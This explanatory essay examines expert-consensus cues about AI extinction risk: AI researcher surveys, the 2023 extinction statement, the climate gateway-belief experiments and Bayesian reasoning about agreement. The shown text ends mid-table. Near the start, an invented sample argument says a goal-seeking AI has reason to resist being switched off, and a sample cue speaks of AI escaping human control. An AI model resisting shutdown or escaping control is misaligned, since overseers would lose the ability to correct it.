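# Expert-consensus cues in AI risk persuasion experiments

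## What a consensus cue is and what AI experts are reported to believe

A consensus cue is a message that reports how many experts hold a view, or what they estimate, without giving their reasons. "Most doctors recommend this vaccine" is an example. In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known cues concern the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Journalists cite surveys of AI researchers, individual scientists give their own percentage estimates, and in May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement about the danger. People who spread these messages hope that a public unable to judge the technical dispute will defer to those who can. Psychologists studying climate communication had developed most of the methods for testing whether this works before anyone applied them to AI.

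A cue differs from an argument in what it gives the reader to examine. Here are two invented messages:

> **Argument.** "Companies train AI systems to reach goals. A system that is good at reaching goals has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. Nobody yet knows how to remove that tendency reliably."

> **Consensus cue.** "Six in ten AI researchers believe that advanced AI could escape human control."

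A reader can dispute the argument directly, for instance by doubting that trained systems have goals in the relevant sense. With the cue (whose number is made up), a reader can dispute only its origin: who counted as a researcher, what question they answered, and whether the figure is right. A reader who accepts the cue has learned something about researchers and must take a further step to reach a conclusion about AI, roughly "they know more than I do, so they probably have good reasons". That step requires much more trust than the argument does. Most real articles mix the two, naming a Nobel laureate and then explaining what worries him. If readers of such an article become more concerned, nobody can tell whether the laureate's name or the explanation caused the change.

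### How an experiment tests a cue

To isolate the effect of the cue, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which reads the message, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and prior worry, so a later difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. But the message may make people more worried simply by reminding them of AI. Giving the control group a neutral paragraph about AI that doesn't mention experts therefore comes much closer to isolating the effect of the expert report than giving it nothing to read.

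In a pre-post design, the same people answer the same question before and after a message. This detects small shifts because each person serves as their own comparison. Without a control group, though, people may also change their answers because they have had longer to think or because they guess what the organisers hope to see. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a self-selected audience at Harvard University before and after an event. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment was already 50.5% before the event, about three times the average among AI researchers. People who start that high are a poor guide to how the general public would respond. The safest design adds a control group, has both groups answer twice, and compares the changes.

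To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated document before collecting data, saying what they expect, which answers they will compare and how they will analyse them. A study with ten outcomes will often show a "significant" difference on one of them by chance, and a team without a preregistered plan can present that difference as the one it set out to find.

Some experimenters ask about worry or support for regulation. Others ask for an extinction estimate, the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which people in the field often call p(doom). Many also measure perceived consensus, a person's estimate of how much experts agree, with a question such as "Out of 100 AI researchers, how many do you think believe this?" If a consensus cue does not change the answer, the reader probably missed or disbelieved it. According to the gateway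 belief model, a theory from climate research, a rise in perceived consensus changes personal beliefs and worry, which in turn change support for action.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size, d: the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter. Suppose people rate their worry from 0 to 10, the control group averages 5.0, the treatment group averages 5.4, and the standard deviation is 2. Then

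d = (5.4 − 5.0) / 2 = 0.2

Psychologists conventionally regard an effect size of 0.2 as small. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group is more worried than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Detecting small effects reliably requires large samples. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around this result runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the message might have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from 0.11 to 0.29.

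### The forms the cue takes for AI

One form of cue reports the percentage of researchers who hold a view or who put a risk above some threshold. This form is the closest to the climate messages.

Another kind of consensus cue reports a probability, sometimes the median answer to a survey, with half the respondents at or below it and half at or above it. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists say "there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That wording makes the median of many individual guesses sound like a joint finding, and it omits severe disempowerment, which the researchers were also asked to consider.

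Often the probability comes from one person. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks; over 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic; and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These numbers are not quite comparable, because Hinton and Hubinger were speaking of human extinction and Amodei of things going "really, really badly". One person's estimate also doesn't show whether other experts agree, and the people who offer estimates are not a random sample. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the large AI laboratories, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,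 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to accept.

The remaining form is the signed statement, a public text whose force comes partly from who signed it. The main example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) notes that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, signed it. Hinton also signed, as did other professors of computer science, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a number of academics and public figures from outside the field.

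The sentence contains no argument or estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, because it concerns what deserves priority. The list of names shows who agreed, but not how many others would have refused. The signatories include company heads, which is unusual because they are warning about their own product. Pollsters and experimenters have since measured how the public reacts to the sentence.

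### What the surveys found

Most of the commonly quoted percentages for what AI experts believe come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. People most often quote the third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

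Respondents first imagined that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

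Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of the 1,321 people who answered the general version, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 51% for a version about humans failing to control advanced AI and 41% for a close variant of the general question. This is why summaries of the survey give a range of 38% to 51%.

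These answers are not fully consistent. More people gave a high probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. The 2022 round had the same problem, with medians of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) suggested that this might only reflect different people answering the two questions, with the middle of the distribution lying close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median doubles from 5% to 10% if 51% of them, rather than 47%, answer 10% or more.

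AI Impacts collected answers for the newest round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, about 10% of the people invited responded, and 1,580 remained after the survey team removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Concern probably rose somewhat, but it did not come close to doubling. A headline such as "Researchers' estimate of AI doom doubles" would be defensible but misleading, because the mean on the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three direct questions together, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% when the 2023 answers are pooled the same way.

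It is uncertain how well the respondents represent AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that worried people were more likely to reply and found none large enough to change the results much. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that activists did not dominate the sample. However, Portfolio reports that the newest round probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues used to select invitees. Some researchers also reject the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to answer after reading them because he thought many took an existential-risk perspective for granted.

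A team at University College London got very different results when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a different, open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, of 3,718 answers sorted by hand, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%).

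Karanam presents this as a corrective to media hype about extinction. It is persuasive as a report on what occupies researchers day to day, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can think extinction 5% likely and still name deepfakes as their greatest worry. The 3.4% also looks less small beside the leading category, which reached only 10.6%. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment would bring the total to at most about 10%, or less if some answers were counted in more than one category.

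More recent expert surveys have measured views of risk less directly. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of forecasting on short-term questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These results include no estimate of extinction risk, and someone can expect a positive effect while giving catastrophe a one-in-ten chance, but the results would still make an effective reassuring cue.

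*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could supply an alarming consensus cue. It reports on 272 international experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, they judged the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 to be above 10% if business continues as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is far short of extinction. A newspaper that shortened the result to "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within five years" would use the same word for events that differ in scale by a factor of thousands.

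Estimates of AI risk also depend on which experts are asked. Grace and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which several groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. All three groups could arguably be called experts, yet the highest median is more than twelve times the lowest.

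### Agreement on a fact and a spread of guesses

The standard climate cue is "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming". The claim about warming is either true or false, and the percentage is the share of climate scientists who accept it. When almost everyone who has studied the evidence accepts a claim, an outsider has a strong reason to accept it too.

"The median researcher says 5%" also mentions experts and a percentage, but here the percentage is the content of the belief, and the message leaves out how many experts share it. If every respondent in 2023 had answered 5%, the median and mean would both have been 5%. The mean on the general question was 16.2% because some people gave very high numbers. Five invented answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same median and mean. Only one of these five people holds the belief that a headline would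 attribute to all of them, and the people who answered 0% and 65% disagree sharply about the risk.

A communicator can turn such estimates into a share by counting everyone at or above a threshold, but the share then depends on the threshold the communicator picks. In the December 2024 answers, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A message based on these answers could therefore cite "half of AI researchers", "a quarter of AI researchers", or "three quarters of AI researchers put the risk below 25%".

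People can also misinterpret a low probability. Someone used to the climate message may take "5%" as the share of experts who are worried, and conclude that the other 95% are not. The number can also sound more alarming than intended. According to Axios, people inside an AI laboratory may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane or a drug, and find it intolerable. Experimenters who show people a probability therefore cannot assume that everyone will interpret it the same way.

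There is also less reason to defer to the number. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that small changes in wording moved many of the answers. The public's estimates are even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who had first seen example odds of rare events gave much lower estimates. This matters for experiments that use an extinction estimate as their outcome, because a cue containing a number can pull answers towards that number without changing what anyone believes about AI.

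AI researchers come closer to agreement on some other questions. In 2023, 86% thought AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. A message citing either figure would resemble the climate cue much more than one citing the familiar 5%, though neither claim is about extinction.

### One question, two opposite cues

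A communicator has a lot of freedom in describing the answers to the five-outcome question from 2023. Every sentence in the table below describes them fairly.

| Result | Alarming wording | Reassuring wording |
|---|---|---|
| 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance | "More than a third of AI researchers see at least a 1-in-10 chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction." | "Most AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction below 10%." |
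| The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% | "The typical AI researcher sees a 1-in-20 chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction." | "The typical AI researcher gives 95% to outcomes less bad than human extinction." |
| 68% thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones | "Nearly a third of AI researchers do not think good outcomes likelier than bad ones." | "Two thirds of AI researchers think good outcomes likelier than bad ones." |

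The alarming and reassuring columns describe many of the same people. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) were therefore optimistic on balance but saw at least a 1-in-20 risk of something like extinction. A campaigner for stricter regulation and an industry spokesman could both cite these people accurately to support opposite messages. An experiment on "what experts believe about AI" therefore always tests the particular statement someone selected, and two teams could use accurate cues from the same survey to move readers in opposite directions.

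## The climate experiments behind the gateway belief model

The 97% agreement among climate scientists on human-caused warming is a much simpler cue than anything available for AI, and few people know about it. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which only 12% of Americans put the agreement at 90% or higher. Earlier surveys had also shown that people who think scientists agree are more likely to support climate policies. That correlation could arise because learning about the consensus changes people's minds, or because people who already accept climate change assume that scientists do too. The team ran an experiment to test the first explanation and proposed the gateway belief model based on the results.

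### The 2015 experiment

The team bought its sample of 1,104 Americans from a commercial survey company, which used quotas to make the sample roughly resemble the national population. Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. They also answered four questions about their own views: whether climate change is happening, how far humans cause it, how much they worry about it, and whether people should do more or less about it. The treatment groups then saw a message about the 97% consensus, while the control group did a short word-sorting task. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

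The experimenters originally wanted to compare ways of presenting the figure, so they used eleven treatments, including plain text, a pie chart and metaphors. For the gateway analysis, they combined all eleven into one treatment group. Average answers, on scales from 0 to 100, changed as follows.

| Answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among climate scientists | 67.0 | 79.7 | +12.7 |
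| Belief that climate change is happening | 73.1 | 77.0 | +3.9 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |
| Worry | 62.8 | 67.3 | +4.5 |
| Support for public action | 75.2 | 76.9 | +1.7 |

These averages include the control group, so they don't show how much of each change the message caused. The team reported a comparison with the control group only for perceived consensus, where the message raised people's estimates by 12.8 points. Much of the later criticism was about the lack of this comparison for the other four answers.

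### From the message to support for action

The gateway belief model describes a chain of effects:

message → perceived consensus → beliefs and worry → support for action

In the gateway belief model, a message about the scientific consensus raises people's estimate of how much scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it. It also makes them more worried, both directly and through these beliefs. As they become more confident and more worried, they support more action. The message doesn't mention any policy, so the model's proponents expect the effect to shrink at each step.

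An effect that reaches an outcome through an intermediate belief is called mediation. To estimate its size, researchers multiply two numbers. The first, a, is the effect of the message on the intermediate belief. The second, b, is the change in the outcome that goes with each one-point change in the intermediate belief. In the 2015 data, a was 12.8 points of perceived consensus, and each of those points went with a 0.15-point rise in the belief that humans cause climate change:

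a × b = 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9

According to the model, the message raised this belief by about 1.9 points out of 100 by changing what people thought scientists believed. The same calculation gives 1.5 points for the belief that climate change is happening (12.8 × 0.12). For worry, it gives 0.9 points directly (12.8 × 0.07) and about 1.3 when the effect through the two beliefs is included.

The last step multiplies each of these by its own link to support for action, which was 0.08 for each belief and 0.19 for worry:

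(1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.3 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5

The team's own coefficients imply that the message increased support for action by about half a point on a 100-point scale. That is a very small effect for a paper whose abstract presents perceived consensus as an important gateway to the public's response. By the same calculation, the message explains less than a third of the 4.5-point rise in worry. Most of that rise probably had another cause, such as spending several minutes on questions about climate change.

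### Why random assignment supports only the first path

Participants were randomly assigned to see a message or not, so the 12.8-point difference in perceived consensus is good evidence that the message caused it. The evidence for the second path is weaker because participants weren't randomly assigned to raise their consensus estimates by a particular amount. They raised them for their own reasons, and the analysis compares those who raised them a lot with those who raised them a little.

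These people may differ in ways that also affect their other answers. For example, someone who wants to please the researchers may raise every answer the second time. The causation could also be reversed, with people becoming more convinced about climate change during the survey and then concluding that scientists must be convinced too.

An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose half the people in each group raise all their answers by 10 points the second time, because the topic now seems more important, and the other half repeat their first answers. In the treatment group, the message's only effect is to add 12 points to everyone's perceived consensus. Belief in climate change then rises by an average of 5 points in both groups, so the message has had no effect on belief.

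Within each group, however, people whose consensus estimate rose by 10 points more also raised their belief by 10 points more. The analysis therefore puts b at 1, and a × b = 12 × 1 = 12. A message with no effect on belief appears to have raised it by 12 points through perceived consensus. A full analysis would also show a direct effect of −12, which cancels the apparent gain and should make a reader suspicious. If the analyst assumes no direct effect, the estimate is still wrong, though it shrinks to about 5.

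*The gateway belief model*, a later replication by the model's proponents, argues that measuring changes within each person in a randomised experiment permits stronger causal conclusions than ordinary survey data. Measuring changes does help, because subtracting the first answer from the second removes stable differences between people, such as education or party. But the invented example already uses only changes, and the error still occurs. To test the second path properly, an experimenter would have to alter perceived consensus at random without affecting beliefs in any other way, and it is hard to think of a message that does only that.

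### Kahan's reanalysis and the authors' replies

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studies how political identity affects people's response to science, reanalyzed the 2015 data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). He compared people who had seen a message with the control group, a comparison missing from the original paper. The two groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action, and he judged the differences negligible in practice too. He also argued that this had been obscured by a misspecified statistical model, one built on wrong assumptions about how the variables are related.

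The first complaint is hard to dismiss, because a reader of the 2015 paper would naturally assume that the treatment group ended up more supportive of action than the control group. The data neither established nor ruled out that difference. The model implies an effect on support of only about half a point, and the two groups were unequal in size, which made such a small difference even harder to detect.

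van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, gave two replies. One was that the theory predicts an indirect effect, and that such an effect can be statistically detectable even when the overall difference between the groups is not. By this reasoning, studies that found no direct effect on policy support could not refute the model unless they had also measured perceived consensus. That is a fair point about the theory, but it offers little comfort to a campaigner, who needs to know whether people who see the message end up more supportive than people who don't.

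The other reply was a much larger experiment, with 6,301 Americans divided equally between treatment and control. To disguise the experiment's purpose, the team mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. It told the treatment group that they would see a random statement from a large database, though everyone in that group saw the 97% message. The team then asked about the new Star Wars film before repeating the climate questions.

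This time the treatment group changed more than the control group on all five outcomes. Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 percentage points with the message and 0.6 without it, an effect size of 0.88. The effect sizes were 0.23 for the belief that humans cause global warming, 0.14 for the belief that it is happening, 0.11 for worry and 0.09 for support for action. These results address Kahan's complaint that the message had no demonstrated effect on beliefs, but they confirm that the effects are small. On a seven-point scale, worry rose by 0.28 in the treatment group and 0.18 in the control group, so the increase without the message was almost two thirds as large.

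Conservatives raised their consensus estimates more than liberals did, perhaps because their average estimate started at 62%, compared with 76% for liberals. Some critics had expected conservatives to resist the message or even move the other way. Despite the larger increase in their estimates, conservatives did not reliably change their own beliefs or worry about climate change more than liberals did.

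### Climate change and genetically modified food

*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) reports a New Zealand experiment that found an indirect effect but no overall effect. The 696 participants, all psychology students, received either a one-sentence message or none. The message stated that 97% or 63% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, or that 97% or 63% of food scientists agree that genetically modified (GM) food is safe.

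The students who read that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their average estimate of the consensus from 79% to 92%. But their belief in human-caused climate change afterwards averaged 5.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44 in the control group. The mediation analysis still gave a significant indirect effect of 0.16 points. For both results to hold, the message must have lowered belief by roughly 0.13 points in some other way, as in the invented example above.

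Kerr and Wilson conclude that the result confirms the model's causal path, but concede that a single message may have little practical value. The first conclusion seems too strong, because they did not randomise the second path either, and people who end a survey with a high estimate of the consensus may differ in other ways from people who end with a low one. A more charitable explanation for the missing overall effect is that the study was too small to detect it. With about 130 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.23, so a true effect of 0.16 remains plausible.

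The students' beliefs about GM food did change. They initially thought that 57% of food scientists considered it safe, and the 97% message raised this to 87%. Their own belief in its safety averaged 4.37 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.02 in the control group, an effect size of about 0.3. The students probably had less settled views on GM food than on climate change, and their initial estimate of the consensus was further from the message's figure. Kerr and Wilson chose 97% to match the climate message and acknowledge that it is unlikely to be the true level of agreement.

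The 63% messages had less effect. The climate version lowered the average estimate from 79% to 67%, but it did not significantly lower belief in climate change. The GM version was so close to students' existing estimates that it did not change them. A percentage can therefore raise, lower or confirm a reader's estimate, depending on what that estimate was initially.

The same two researchers also tested the second path with a panel study, questioning 356 students more than once to see whether earlier estimates of the consensus predicted later beliefs. They presented the result as a failed test of the model, and van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach disputed that interpretation in a letter to the journal's editors. A panel study establishes which answer came first, but without random assignment it cannot rule out every other cause.

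### The test in 27 countries

Most of these experiments tested Americans, many of whom doubt that humans cause climate change. For *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people across six continents, mainly through social media and mailing lists. The sample was young and educated, and national groups ranged from 634 people in Germany to 9 in Lebanon, so it does not represent the public of any country. The study's strengths are its size, its preregistered plan and an unusually good control message.

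One group read "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening". A second group read the same sentence, followed by a statement that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis. The control group read "97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice per day". This control message addressed a problem in earlier studies. People who have just read the number 97 may give a higher answer to any percentage question, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Because the control group had also read 97%, anchoring could not easily explain a difference between the groups.

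The standard message still substantially raised perceived consensus, with an effect size of 0.47. The average person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. The effect was about half that in the 2019 American study, and the dentists may be part of the reason. The new participants also had less room to raise their estimates, because they already put the consensus at about 85% on average.

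The effects on people's own views were much smaller. The effect size was 0.06 for the belief that climate change is happening and 0.10 for the belief that humans cause it. For worry it was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.10, which includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant by a conventional test. Većkalov and colleagues relied mainly on the Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about five times as likely if the message increased worry as if it did not, which they describe as moderate support. An effect on worry is therefore more likely than not, but it is tiny, since an effect size of 0.05 puts the average reader of the message above 52% of the control group.

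The effect size for support for public action was 0.02, and the Bayes factor slightly favoured no effect. Većkalov and colleagues note that this result does not test the gateway model, because they did not measure most beliefs before the message and so could not trace its effect through them. The result is still discouraging for communicators, who would most like to know whether the message increases support for action.

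People who read the added sentence about a crisis did not worry more, support more action, or believe more strongly that climate change is a crisis than people who read the standard message. They did raise their estimate of how many climate scientists call it a crisis, with an effect size of 0.23 against the control group. Većkalov and colleagues suggest either that participants already knew roughly how many scientists see a crisis, since their initial estimates were only about 4 points too low, or that 88% was not high enough to persuade them.

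This null result matters for AI because most of the available cues resemble "Climate change is a crisis" more than the statement about what causes warming. The crisis statement is a judgement about how bad something is and how urgently people should respond, as is the claim that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In this experiment, the judgement did not increase worry more than the fact about what causes warming, though people who have heard for years about a climate crisis may respond differently to a newer danger.

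### Whether the effects survive outside a survey

Kahan has also questioned whether effects from an online experiment would persist in ordinary life, where people meet competing messages and have political reasons to accept some and reject others. The 2015 team conceded that a controlled experiment may overstate the effect for this reason, but replied that its participants saw the message only once, while a real campaign would repeat it many times through various trusted messengers. Repetition may help less than this suggests, because in the 27-country study the message changed perceived consensus less among people who already knew it.

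The survey format probably increases the effect. Participants guess the level of agreement and then learn that it is 97%, so a person who guessed 60% notices being wrong by 37 points. Većkalov and colleagues say they kept this procedure because it makes the message more effective. Someone who sees 97% on a poster has made no guess to compare it with and may barely notice the number.

Researchers also dispute what the large change in perceived consensus means. A participant who reads "97%" and answers "97%" a few minutes later may have changed their mind about scientists, or may only remember the number and realise that the researchers want to see it again. The preprint *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses the 2019 American data and the 27-country data, and concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions. Većkalov and colleagues also cite studies that detected the change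 days and weeks later, which makes it less likely that participants only wanted to please the researchers. The delay does not rule out memory, however, because people can remember a number for weeks without believing it.

The small effect on beliefs is easier to explain if perceived consensus changes partly because participants remember the number they were shown. Learning about a consensus may be quite persuasive, but many participants may have learned only which number to give. Or they may believe the number and still see little reason to change their own view. The experiments so far cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

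Većkalov and colleagues defend the small effects by arguing that a one-sentence message costs almost nothing and can reach millions of people. This is reasonable if the effect is real and lasts. The argument is stronger for beliefs and worry, where there is at least some evidence of an effect, than for support for action.

### Other topics and pooled results

van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination in a preregistered meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies. They found that seeing a consensus message once raised perceived consensus by 0.55 and people's own belief in the scientific claim by 0.12, on a scale almost identical to d. The pooled results are close to those from the 27 countries, so the gap between the two effects is not a peculiarity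 of one survey.

Averages of this kind hide topics where the second effect did not appear. *When experts matter* reports preregistered experiments with 5,087 people in Spain, in which consensus messages made people more confident that GM organisms are safe but did not change their beliefs about vaccines. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* (2021) applied a version of the gateway model to medicinal cannabis, with perceived risk in place of climate beliefs. The message changed estimates of how many scientists agree, but no other path in the model was significant. In German studies, climate messages similarly improved estimates of the consensus but did not clearly change broader attitudes.

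*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), by Rode, Remshard and colleagues, including van der Linden, is more favourable to the model. They pooled tests of the model's paths and concluded that highlighting the consensus on climate change increases support for public action. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but the second path still lacks random assignment. If participants' wish to please the researchers inflates b in each study, it also inflates the pooled average.

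### Lowering perceived consensus

If the model is right, persuading people that scientists disagree should weaken their beliefs. Logemann, Rode and colleagues tested this in *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) by reanalysing two earlier American experiments. Both used the Oregon petition, which claims that 31,487 American scientists signed a statement denying human-caused climate change. Its long list of names makes disagreement look common.

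In the larger experiment, with 755 people, those who saw the petition estimated the consensus at 63% on average afterward, against 72% in the control group. They also scored lower on all four other questions, though by much less. On seven-point scales, the difference was 0.15 for worry and 0.20 for support for action. In the smaller experiment, all 207 participants had seen the 97% message a week earlier. Those who then saw the petition gave lower consensus estimates than those who did not and were slightly less sure that climate change is happening, but their worry and support for action were not significantly lower.

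The intermediate steps did not fit the model well. In the larger experiment, people whose consensus estimate fell further showed significantly larger falls in support for action, but not in belief or worry. The petition also makes a claim about the climate, so it could have changed beliefs without first changing anyone's view of scientists. Both samples leaned liberal, and Logemann and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. They suggest that beliefs may be harder to undermine than to strengthen, which is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment designed to compare the two.

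### What to expect from AI experiments

The three largest bodies of evidence give the following effect sizes, each comparing people who saw a consensus message with people who did not.

| Evidence | Perceived consensus | Own beliefs | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues, US, 2019 | 0.88 | 0.14 and 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Većkalov and colleagues, 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.06 and 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
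| van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 43 experiments | 0.55 | 0.12 | – | – |

In the climate experiments, people's own beliefs changed an eighth to a quarter as much as their perceptions of what scientists believe. An AI experiment that measures only perceived consensus could therefore find a large effect even if readers were about as worried as before.

A small AI experiment could miss a real effect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47, a study needs about 70 people in each group. It needs about 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.10, and about 6,300 for the 0.05 effect on worry. An AI study with 300 people per group could therefore find no change in worry even if the cue works as well as the climate message does. A large change in worry in a study of that size would probably mean that the message contained more than a consensus cue, or that people's views on AI are much easier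 to change than their views on climate.

The second possibility is worth taking seriously, because the New Zealand students did change their minds about GM food. But an expert-consensus cue about AI risk also has to work without a figure like 97% agreement. The pattern to look for in AI experiments is the one found in the climate experiments, a large change in what people think experts believe and a small change in what they believe themselves. That pattern comes almost entirely from messages reporting near-unanimous agreement on a fact.

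## What people infer when experts agree, or only partly agree

In the climate experiments, participants accepted the reported figure far more readily than they changed their own views. A person can believe that 97% of climate scientists agree and still learn little about the climate from it, because the value of their agreement depends on why they agree. It is strong evidence if they are good at telling true claims from false ones, but no evidence if ideology or fear for their funding would have led them to agree whether or not the claim was true.

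### How much agreement should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write C for "the claim is true" and A for "nearly all scientists accept the claim". A listener who learns A should then believe the claim with probability

P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the listener's belief in the claim before hearing that scientists agree. P(A | C) is the chance that scientists would agree if the claim were true, and P(A | not C) is the chance if it were false.

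Suppose a listener starts at 50% and thinks scientists would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The report moves her to 90%:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

Another listener also starts at 50%, but he thinks scientists would probably agree even on a false claim, with probability 0.7. He moves only to about 56%:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56

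Both listeners believe the report completely and reason correctly. They differ only in how likely they think scientists are to agree on a false claim, and most of the cue's effect depends on that estimate. If the first listener became certain that scientists would agree on a true claim, raising that probability from 0.9 to 1, her confidence in the claim would end at 91% instead of 90%.

The effect also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. A doubter who starts at 10% ends at 50% if they trust scientists as much as the first listener does, but at only 12.5% if they are as suspicious as the second. Someone who starts at 95% can gain at most five percentage points. A sample of mostly confident believers and suspicious doubters will therefore change little on average. The small effects in the climate experiments are consistent with people responding rationally, but also with people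 ignoring the message.

### What agreement reveals about the scientists

These two listeners had fixed opinions of scientists, but most people are unsure how skilled or honest climate scientists are. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues point out in *Learning About Scientists from Climate Consensus Messaging* that the level of agreement is evidence about both qualities. Scientists who disagree widely cannot all share one bias or all be reliably right. Wide agreement makes both a shared bias and reliable accuracy more plausible.

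An invented example shows how this works. A listener imagines 100 scientific fields, each judging one claim, and half the claims are true.

| Kind of field | Number of fields | Agree on a true claim | Agree on a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, and always finds the truth | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Biased, and accepts the claim regardless | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Confused, and never reaches agreement | 40 | 0 | 0 |

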